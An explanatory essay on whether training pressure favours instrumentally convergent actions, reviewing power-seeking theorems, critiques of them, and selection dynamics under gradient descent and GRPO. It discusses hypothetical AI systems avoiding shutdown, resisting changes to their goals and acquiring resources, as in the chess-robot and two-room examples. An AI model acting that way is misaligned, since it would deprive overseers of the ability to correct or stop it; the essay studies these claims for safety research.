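# Whether selection pressure on learned behaviour favours instrumentally convergent actions

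## What instrumentally convergent actions are and how training selects behaviour

An instrumentally convergent action is one that helps an agent achieve a wide range of different goals. For example, someone who wants to open a clinic and someone who wants to sail round the world both have reason to earn money first. The usual examples for artificial intelligence are acquiring resources, staying in operation and keeping options open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls an action instrumental to an objective if it helps to achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental if it helps to achieve a range of objectives. The paper's theorems concern how often such actions are optimal.

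The idea that AI systems would tend towards such actions goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His stock example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) sorted the drives into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. The chess robot would benefit from more resources, such as computing power and money for chess books and tutors. Self-protection covers its goals as well as its hardware. If an engineer tried to make it value checkers too, it would have a reason to resist, because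 the change would make it play less chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues roughly that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because attaining them would help an agent achieve its goal, across a wide range of situations and final goals (goals pursued for their own sake). He lists self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, though filing one keeps a person out of trouble that would interfere with most other aims.

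The instrumental convergence thesis has more conditions than its short versions suggest. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes an agent whose goal extends some way into the future; without such a goal, the agent has no use for surviving. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of more intelligence. One that can't gather resources easily may find them not worth the effort, and an agent may even rewrite its own final goals so that others can trust its promises. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a more general objection from the philosopher Gallow, that picking an agent's desires at random produces a bias towards certain choices but doesn't guarantee them. Gallow's analysis still finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more options open later, so the disagreement is about how strong the tendency is.

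Nothing so far involves training. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, and said he did not care whether its builders had used neural networks, genetic algorithms or anything else. The method matters a good deal for current systems, because nobody writes a goal into them directly.

### How training produces behaviour

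Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula that turns an input, such as a text or a picture of a game board, into an output, such as the next word or a move. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine which output each input produces. Programmers specify an objective and a learning algorithm instead of setting each parameter themselves. The algorithm then searches for parameters that do better on the objective (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, 2019).

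The standard algorithm is gradient descent. For every parameter at once, it computes whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and how steeply. It then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process a great many times. In symbols, one update is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the size of the step.

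In supervised learning, the error comes from comparing the network's output with a known answer. A network that sorts photographs is trained on thousands of labelled photographs, and L measures how far its own labels are from the right ones. Language models begin in much the same way, with the text itself supplying the known answers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes pre-training as learning to predict what comes next in a book, a news article or a piece of code, given the part before it.

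Reinforcement learning has no answer key. An agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action; the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, which for a neural network means its whole trained behaviour. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, after which the environment usually goes back to its starting configuration. The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in the episode, often with later rewards counted for less:

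G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second and so on, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full. Delaying a reward by ten steps leaves it with about 90 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.99, and about a tenth of one per cent at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so the best policy takes the action with the largest immediate reward.

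Gradient descent still adjusts the model, and in many common methods it makes an action more probable when a better return than usual follows. The result is learned behaviour, which is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations. Selection pressure is the tendency of a process like this to make a kind of behaviour more common because it scores better. The term comes from biology, and as in biology, no one has to intend the outcome.

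### Useful to a goal, or strengthened by training

Two claims about convergent actions are easy to confuse. The first is that the action would help an agent that has a goal and plans how to reach it. The second is that a training process makes the action more common, whether or not the agent plans or has goals.

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that instrumentally convergent actions are useful. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) says this argument requires an agent that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about such agents that could turn out to be false for some of them. The claim that training strengthens these actions rests on a different principle. *The behavioral selection model for predicting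 AI motivations* states in general form that we should expect an AI to have cognitive patterns that produce behaviour which causes those same patterns to be selected. Under this principle, a motive is only one kind of cognitive pattern, and training would favour a reflex equally if it scored as well.

A toy experiment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) shows that either can occur without the other. In a small grid environment with an off-switch, the agent must walk through a narrow corridor to a goal cell. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. One cell in the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at its 100-step limit. A button off the direct route disables the freezing.

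Pressing the button gives a much higher average return. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this environment, gives 8 steps for the direct route and 12 for the detour by the button. The detour therefore always returns 50 − 12 = 38. The direct route returns 42 if nothing happens and −100 if the freeze strikes, which averages −29. A planner would press the button whether it wanted to reach the goal or anything else at the far end of the corridor. In that sense, pressing it is a small example of a convergent action.

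Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on this task, A2C and Rainbow, each with a small network of two hidden layers of 100 nodes. A2C learned to press the button. Its learning rule uses the returns that follow the agent's own behaviour, and episodes in which it pressed the button had higher returns. The rule doesn't depend on whether the network has a goal or can foresee the freeze, so it would have made pressing more likely even in a network that did no planning and had merely linked one picture of the grid with one move.

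Rainbow did not learn to press the button, although the grid and the rewards were the same. Rainbow estimates, for each action, the return that would follow if the agent acted as well as possible from then on. The freeze overrides the agent's move, so when the agent proposes "left", the environment executes "up" and the agent stays where it is. Leike and colleagues had Rainbow record the executed move, so the bad outcomes lowered the estimate for "up". The estimate for "left" still reflected only the episodes in which the agent did go left, and by that estimate the direct route is worth 42, more than the detour's 38. The button was as useful as before, but training did not favour pressing it. The result depends on this detail, and Leike and colleagues say that they had to change their implementation slightly to get it. A grid of a few dozen cells is weak evidence about large systems, but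 it is enough to prove that the two claims are separate.

Both kinds of case also occur outside the grid. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for, if it optimises for anything. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in, but it does not optimise for anything itself. They add that plants mostly carry out heuristics that evolution has selected. A plant that grows towards the light acquires a resource without planning to. An OpenAI experiment that Carlsmith discusses is an intermediate case. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The agents learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, though they were rewarded only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders. It is unclear how much planning this involved, and Carlsmith does not claim to know.

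By contrast, the Go-playing program AlphaGo does plan. Staying switched on is as useful for winning at Go as Omohundro supposed it to be for winning at chess. But AlphaGo models only the board, as Carlsmith notes, and no move on the board affects the power supply, so training had no behaviour that kept the system on to strengthen. Training can also discourage a useful action. Carlsmith expects developers to penalise power-seeking wherever they can see it, which would make visible power-seeking rarer even in a system whose objectives it would serve.

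A planner can take a convergent action at the first opportunity because it can work out the consequences beforehand, but a process that scores behaviour can favour an action only after it has occurred. Omohundro similarly said in the 2008 talk that evolution and economic competition can act only on weaknesses that some competitor already exploits, whereas a system that examines itself can consider weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

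Selection favours whatever behaviour earns a good score, which is not necessarily self-preservation or acquisition. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich dispute the argument that AI systems will undergo natural selection, but not the separate argument from usefulness. Their counterexample is domestication. Breeders selected animals over many generations and got docility, even though there was plenty of competition between the animals for a place in the next generation.

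### The better tool

A small example makes the matter concrete. A software agent works for 10 steps, and each step of ordinary work earns a reward of 1. On its first step it may instead acquire a better tool. That step earns 0, and each of the 9 later steps then earns 1.2. Without discounting, the two returns are

- working from the start: 10 × 1 = 10
- acquiring the tool first: 0 + 9 × 1.2 = 10.8

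Acquiring the tool is a modest form of resource acquisition. It is convergent because the agent gets a fifth more done per step whatever the work is, whether sorting invoices or testing code. However, the agent with the tool is behind the agent without it for the first five steps. It draws level at step 6, when both have earned 6, and is ahead from step 7 onwards.

The usefulness claim holds here, since a planner who cared about total output over the 10 steps would acquire the tool and end up 0.8 better off. Whether the strengthening claim holds depends on how the training process scores the first step. If it counts only the reward on that step, acquiring the tool scores 0 and not acquiring it scores 1. If it counts the return of the whole episode, acquiring the tool scores 10.8 and not acquiring it scores 10. The agent, the tool and the rewards are the same in both cases, so knowing them,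 or knowing that tools are useful, isn't enough to tell whether training strengthens tool acquisition. We also have to ask which behaviours a given way of scoring makes more common.

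## Whether theorems about power-seeking apply to trained agents

There may be a way to predict what training favours without looking at how it scores each action. If power is useful for almost any goal, and training gives an agent some goal or other, we could expect the agent to seek power whatever the goal turned out to be. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Training produces an agent that has a goal and is competent at pursuing it.
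2. The agent will face choices that leave it with more or less power.
3. For most possible goals, the best choice is one that leaves it with more power.
4. The goal that training produces is roughly a random draw from the possible goals, so what holds for most goals probably holds for this one.

Several theorems support the claim about most goals. The random draw is much weaker, and most of the dispute is about it.

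### Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes. These are environments with a finite number of states and actions, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A goal in this setting is a reward function, which gives every state a number. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

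POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

Here V* is the discounted return from state s under the best policy for the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor in front makes POWER a weighted average of the reward per step, because without it the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

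Their main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a left room, a right room, or a shutdown state, and it can never leave whichever it enters. Each room has an entrance and two places beyond it. In the right room, the agent can stay in either place or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one of the two, and if it visits the other, it has to step back on the next move.

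Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent collects the same number for ever, which is 0.5 on average. An agent in the right-hand room can pick the better of two numbers, which averages 0.67. An agent in the left-hand room averages only about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the better of its two places may be the one where the agent can't stay.

If the aim is to maximise average reward over an unlimited future, and we draw the rewards as above, the best first move is to go right for about 47 per cent of reward functions, go left for 29 per cent and shut down for 24 per cent. Staying on is therefore best for about 76 per cent of reward functions.

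These percentages depend on how we draw the rewards. Turner and colleagues remove that dependence by comparing each reward function with its own rearrangements. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards in the left-hand room with those of the matching states in the right-hand room makes going right better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right. The reverse doesn't always hold, because the agent can stay in both places on the right but in only one on the left. All the rearrangements of a reward function make up its orbit. When Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit at least as many rearrangements favour it as oppose it.

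The same argument applies to shutdown. If shutting down is best, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a place where the agent could stay makes it best to go there instead. The two rooms have three such places between them, so each reward function that makes shutdown best can be turned into at least three that make staying on best. In bigger environments the imbalance can be much larger. Turner and colleagues use a position in the video game Pac-Man where the player dies at once by going left but can reach thousands of other end points by going elsewhere. Most reward functions on Pac-Man's states make staying alive best, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

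Much depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts. Each of the three next states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is as likely to be best as entering either one of the rooms, and the extra options on the right make no difference. The theorem about shutdown covers the opposite extreme, agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future.

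Turner and colleagues acknowledge two gaps between this result and a trained agent. Their theorems cover only optimal policies, and learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. The count also weights every rearrangement equally, but developers try to write good reward functions, so they will choose some rearrangements far more often than others. They add that it may still be hard to find a rearrangement that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking.

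### Replacing optimality with retargetability

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, tried to close the gap about optimality. They treat a decision procedure, which may be a whole training process, as a box that takes in a setting θ and gives out the probability of each outcome. The setting could be a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if there is one rearrangement φ that always turns a preference for A into a preference for B:

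if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

If n rearrangements all do this and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

Suppose a game of Pac-Man has three possible endings: the ghost eats the player, the player gets a cherry, or the player gets an apple. The agent values one ending at 10, one at 5 and one at 0. There are six ways to assign these values to the endings. Two give the 10 to death and four give it to a fruit, so twice as many favour survival.

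The count also works for agents that don't maximise anything. An agent that picked one of the three endings at random and then steered towards it would survive more often than not. The theorem excludes procedures that choose A whatever their settings, such as one that always chooses death.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to learning to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects treasure in a temple. They imagine giving a fixed reward for each kind of item that the player holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any choice of rewards, so it isn't retargetable from staying to leaving. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would be retargetable in this way. The first room contains a key, and the extra rooms contain a sword. If the algorithm produced an agent that stayed for the key, swapping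 the rewards for key and sword would produce one that left for the sword. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is probably more retargetable still.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" concludes, with some speculation, that better training methods will be more retargetable and so will more often produce agents that seek power. This seems plausible as far as competence goes, because an agent can't learn to use an option it never discovers.

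They also describe a case in which counting settings gives opposite answers about survival, depending on how long after the action the rewards apply. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the rewards attach to the first move, most settings lead to death, because four of the five moves are fatal. If the rewards attach to what is on the screen a thousand steps later, most settings favour the ladder, because many more screens lie beyond it.

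The retargetability argument still assumes that training settings are drawn at random. Most settings may lead to power-seeking, but developers don't choose them at random. Developers want a training process that they can point at many outcomes, and the same flexibility lets them point it at a good one. Turner and Tadepalli list an AI that shares human interests among the cases where their results give no cause for concern.

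### A goal compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training more directly. They assume that the agent learns a goal, and they represent this goal as a reward function that may differ from the one the developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training are optimal. Training can't select among these goals, because the same actions are optimal for all of them in the states that the agent has visited.

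When researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with the rewards. After the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state that it never met in training. One action shuts it down and the others lead elsewhere. Training puts no limits on the rewards of unvisited states, so we can rearrange those rewards freely and the result is still a training-compatible goal. Their proof compares the shutdown state with a recurrent state, which is one that the agent can return to again and again:

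- The agent collects the shutdown reward once. It collects the recurrent state's reward V times, where V counts the visits and gives later ones less weight.
- Suppose that V is greater than 1 and shutting down is nevertheless best. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than the recurrent state.
- Exchange the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward V times by staying on, or the lower one once by shutting down, so shutting down is no longer best.

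Suppose each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that oppose it, one for each of n recurrent states. Then at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

The discount factor determines how many states count. If the agent needs k steps to reach a state and can then stay there, V is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, V exceeds 1 only for states one step away, while at γ = 0.99 it does so for states up to 459 steps away. A goal with a short horizon therefore gives a much weaker result in the same environment.

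The result rests on these assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Every goal in the training-compatible set is equally likely to be the one it learns.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high enough for V to exceed 1 in at least one recurrent state.
- The agent can't get from the new situation to any state that it visited in training.

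Some of these assumptions are ordinary simplifications. The ban on negative rewards matters more than it might seem to, because an agent penalised for every further step may have good reason to stop early. Counting the shutdown reward only once also makes the conclusion easier to reach, whereas in the two-room example the agent went on collecting it for ever.

The assumption of equal likelihood matters most. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls it Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward and treats it as a separate step in the argument. Exchanging rewards shows only that counterparts opposed to shutdown exist. To conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown, we must also assume that training is as likely to produce each counterpart as the original. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still cites these theorems as proof of power-seeking for optimal policies and learned goals.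 The proofs are valid, but their conclusion about learned goals depends on the equal-likelihood assumption.

### Does training pick goals at random?

Turner, who has become one of the sharper critics of this line of work, argued in an online discussion that the assumption behind Krakovna and Kramar's result makes bad predictions about trained networks. He had studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region in the top-right corner. Very many reward functions are compatible with that training. One of them rewards reaching the cheese in mazes like the training mazes and reaching the bottom-left square in all others. If training drew from this set at random, the network's behaviour in new mazes could be almost anything, and it would hardly ever look for cheese or head for the top right.

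The mouse tended to go to the top-right corner and to look for cheese once it was near. Turner had predicted something like this, reasoning that a network develops motivations tied to the obvious things that accompanied reward in training. In his view, the random draw gave this behaviour almost no probability.

CoinRun seems to support the same conclusion. The agent's behaviour in new levels was wrong but not arbitrary, since it kept doing something that had worked in every training level. The formal assumption would have allowed the agent to have any goal in the new levels.

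Krakovna replied that the result was meant to show that we can predict power-seeking without knowing an agent's goal, not to predict which goal it learns. She also pointed out that wanting cheese or wanting to be in the corner is a goal compatible with training in a broad sense, and that power would be useful for many such goals. Another participant added that the network only needs to act as though it were maximising a reward function, and doesn't need to contain anything resembling one.

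Krakovna may well be right that power-seeking would often follow from goals like these. But showing this requires a new argument about the goals that networks do learn, and the figure n/(n + 1) can't be applied to them. Much would depend on the exact goal. A mouse that only wants to reach the corner loses nothing if someone switches it off after it arrives, but one that wants to stay there would lose something. Turner said he still expected convergent behaviour from systems that pursue goals, but he thought the theorem gave no good reason to expect it.

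In an older disagreement, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told Turner that reasoning about optimal policies was misguided. The optimal policy for human reproduction might have people born with unlimited knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. An optimal policy in an environment like the real world would need unlimited computation, and Ngo thought of it as a cheat sheet rather than a skill. He also doubted that the goals a network might learn look much like the space of reward functions. Perhaps gradient descent easily produces networks that follow rules but hardly ever produces good planners. Networks could then score well on almost any reward function without showing any convergent behaviour.

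Turner at first defended his approach, arguing that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start and that one can add the complications later. He also argued that since we can see that most goals go better if the agent stays on, a capable agent should be able to see it too, even if its policy is far from optimal. He later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right and that he had been seriously wrong to disagree. He has also said that he regrets the time he spent on the power-seeking papers.

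Turner's more specific answer holds for an agent that already has a long-term goal, understands shutdown and chooses by comparing consequences. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using internally represented goals. Ngo asked whether training produces such agents, and the theorems assume that it does.

### What would follow from random goals

Even if we assume that an agent's desires are drawn at random, this may support weaker conclusions about power-seeking than it seems to. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn in a way that favours no outcome in advance. He proves that for any two plans, however elaborate, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

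With three or more options, some biases do appear, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble averages over good and bad outcomes, so its value tends to be middling, while an act with a certain result can be very good or very bad and is therefore more often the best option. The effect can be modest. In one example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

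The bias towards keeping options open, which Gallow also finds, differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose that an agent, Sia, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices later, so if she picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

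A reader of Gallow's draft objected that his models leave out actions that put an agent in a better position for later. The reader expected that in a long task where technology and resources give more control over the world, most random desires would favour acquiring them early. Gallow answered that more plans pass through the powerful position, which creates a bias towards acquiring them, but that those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which creates a bias against it. He didn't know which bias would be stronger.

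The best reply to Gallow is probably the reader's next comment, that we can infer little about classes of plans from the fact that any two particular plans are equally likely to be preferred. For example, if an agent can take only one of ten prizes, and a different prize is offered each day, each prize may be equally likely to be its favourite, but nine of the ten plans begin by waiting. Similarly, nearly all of the best plans in some environment might begin with "improve technology", even though no single plan is more likely to be preferred than any other.

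In the same comment, the reader proposed an environment without chance, in which improving technology makes each later action stronger without adding new ones. Neither of Gallow's biases would apply there, but the reader still expected most random desires to favour the improvement. The example is not a proof, but it shows that Gallow's result about pairs of plans does not refute the usual claim about first steps.

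In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a qualified defence of the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. More power means a wider range of lotteries, and he defines "wider" in several ways. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the range is wider in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk to get there. If a position offers only a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries plus some extras, the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other.

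Survival fits this scheme fairly well, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could roughly reproduce it by doing nothing. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents prefer.

His proof uses a choice between two positions, and which one is more powerful depends on what the agent wants. With ten outcomes, the first position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine with a chance of 1/9 each. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, because it can then avoid the disaster for certain instead of with probability 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome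 prefers the second, because 1/4 is better than 1/9.

Tarsney argues that his negative result matters less when the power available is very great. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be attractive to an agent with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence predicts much less in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can get close to that position and trying has serious drawbacks. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems are random or nearly random.

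### From what is useful to what an agent does

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help to achieve many goals from the claim that agents with those goals will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. He adds that the argument for catastrophic risk needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which goes well beyond avoiding shutdown.

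He also objects to counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, and the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

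A defender can give up the counting argument and argue from usefulness instead. Omohundro's chess robot would have no more reason to enter Dreamland than to be switched off, since it could not play chess in either case. This is a good reply, but it depends on the robot's goal and no longer follows from the structure of the environment alone.

Thorstad's most important objection for trained agents is that the number of rearranged goals that favour staying on matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will shut down, even though most rearrangements of those values would make it stay on. Thorstad gives the example of a person who helps an old lady across the road and doesn't rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make the person any more likely to have turned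 out a criminal. To know how easily an agent could have acquired other values, we would need an account of how it learns, and Turner and colleagues' model contains none.

The best answer, which draws on Krakovna and Kramar, is that upbringing shapes a person's values in situations much like those they will meet later, whereas an AI system may face situations its training never covered. CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards are correct. Thorstad expects this problem to shrink as systems become more capable and train on more varied data. He reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what it would do as an agent, and his broader claim about varied training also needs testing.

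A defender also doesn't need a figure as high as 90 per cent. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair point about caution, but it doesn't show that the chance is 50 per cent. The theorems can't show this either without some reason to think that training treats the rearranged goals alike.

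### The missing learning rule

None of these models includes the learning process. Turner and colleagues start with the best policy for a given reward function. Turner and Tadepalli treat training as a black box and study how its output changes with its settings, and Krakovna and Kramar replace training with a draw from a set of possible goals.

In the example of the agent with the better tool, a count over kinds of work would favour acquiring it regardless of how training scored the first step. To tell whether training will strengthen that action, we need to know which actions the agent tries, which results training counts, and how those results change the probability that the agent acts the same way again.

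## How training makes a behaviour more or less common

The simplest training process to analyse makes each behaviour more or less common in proportion to its score. Suppose a fraction p of the attempts at a task begin by acquiring the better tool and score a, while the rest start work at once and score b. The mean score is

m = pa + (1 − p)b

and after one round of reweighting, the share of attempts that acquire the tool is pa/m. Since a − m equals (1 − p)(a − b), the share changes by

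Δp = pa/m − p = p(1 − p)(a − b)/m

When training scores the whole episode, attempts that acquire the tool score 10.8 and the others score 10. If 1 per cent of attempts acquire the tool, the mean score is 10.008, and one round of training raises that share to about 1.08 per cent. If no attempt acquires the tool, the share stays at zero, however useful the tool would have been.

A gain of 0.08 of a percentage point compounds, because each round multiplies the ratio of tool-acquiring attempts to the others by 1.08. The share of tool-acquiring attempts passes one half after 60 rounds and 99 per cent after 120. The outcome also depends on how many steps of future reward the score counts. If training counted only the reward on the first step, a would be 0 and b would be 1, and the behaviour would disappear in one round.

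### The general rule

The same reasoning works for any number of behaviours and for traits that come in degrees. Let w be the score of an attempt, z the amount of some trait in it, and E an average over all attempts. After reweighting, the average amount of the trait is E[wz]/E[w]. Subtracting the old average gives

ΔE[z] = E[wz]/E[w] − E[z] = Cov(w, z)/E[w]

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to score above average and negative if they tend to score below it. When z is 1 for attempts that acquire the tool and 0 for the rest, the covariance is p(1 − p)(a − b), as before.

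Biologists know this as the selection term of the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies. The trait can be anything. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives eye colour, mating behaviour and affinity for a resource as examples. The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait itself between generations, such as those from mutations.

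*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls the equation an accounting correspondence, not a law of evolution in its own right. That is fair, because the equation follows from the definitions and no experiment could refute it. But it also doesn't show whether acquiring tools scores well, so anyone who argues that training favours a convergent action has to establish the covariance separately. The number of goals the action would serve isn't in the equation, and it matters only if it affects how the action and the score vary together in the attempts that training evaluates.

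Under proportional reweighting, adding the same amount to every score slows the spread of the higher-scoring behaviour. If every attempt received an extra 100 points, the scores would be 110.8 and 110, and the tool would take about 630 rounds instead of 60 to reach half of all attempts, even though its advantage would still be 0.8 points. Many reinforcement learning methods avoid this by comparing each score with an average.

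### Why rare behaviours grow slowly

Gradient descent changes how common a behaviour is only indirectly. A language model, for example, computes a number called a logit for each possible next word, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The higher a word's logit is relative to the others, the more probable the word.

With only two options, the difference between their logits, θ, determines the probability p of acquiring the tool: p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The expected score is b + p(a − b), so its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(a − b). A gradient step of size η therefore changes θ by η times that slope, and p by about

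Δp ≈ η p²(1 − p)²(a − b)

Apart from the constants, this is the earlier rule with an extra factor of p(1 − p). A rare behaviour has little effect on the expected score, so the step is small, and a step of a given size changes a small probability only slightly. Under proportional reweighting, a behaviour that starts at a share of 1 per cent takes 60 rounds to reach one half, and one that starts at 0.1 per cent takes 90. With plain gradient steps, starting at 0.1 per cent takes about nine times as long as starting at 1 per cent. Not every method has this extra factor. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* notes that some softmax learning rules follow the proportional pattern.

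Slow growth can also let a lower-scoring behaviour become common first. Suppose 5 per cent of attempts use a shortcut that scores 10.5, one attempt in a thousand acquires the tool and scores 10.8, and all the others score 10. A plain gradient step raises the shortcut's logit about 30 times as much as the tool's. Once most attempts use the shortcut, the average score is close to 10.5, and the tool's lead over the average has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.3. Acquiring the tool would still become the most common behaviour eventually, but the training run may end before that happens. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics and the importance of a model's starting point with a toy model.

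In practice, training works from samples. GRPO, a common method for language models, draws a group of attempts at the same task and compares their scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a simple version with groups of eight. The method subtracts the group's mean from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours or disfavours that attempt. If all eight scores are equal, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the model.

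When 1 per cent of attempts acquire the tool, about 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no such attempt, so training on those groups cannot favour the tool. In a group with exactly one such attempt, that attempt scores 10.8 and the other seven score 10, which gives it an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. A tool that raised the return to only 10.08 would get the same 2.6, because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This holds only if nothing else affects the scores. Real attempts differ for many reasons, and in a group of eight those differences can easily hide a small benefit.

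### Behaviours that never occur

The condition that a behaviour must already occur before training can make it more common matters in practice, even though a softmax policy never gives an option a probability of exactly zero. A behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts has only about a 1.3 per cent chance of appearing in a run of 12,800. The post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which parts of the policy space the reward function evaluates.

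This matters for convergent actions because many of them bring a benefit only after several steps. Suppose that acquiring a very useful tool takes three consecutive steps, each of which the agent chooses 1 per cent of the time. The full sequence occurs once in a million attempts. The first step occurs in one attempt in a hundred, nearly always without the other two, and takes the place of a step of ordinary work. Attempts that begin the sequence therefore score about 9 on average, while the rest score 10. Training makes the first step rarer, which makes the full sequence rarer too. In this way, selection can miss a useful sequence that a planner would find.

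A pre-trained language model has learned to predict text in which many people get money, tools or permission before they begin a job, so it may already give the whole sequence of actions a fair probability. An argument that training can't find convergent actions is therefore weaker for such a model than for a network that starts with random parameters.

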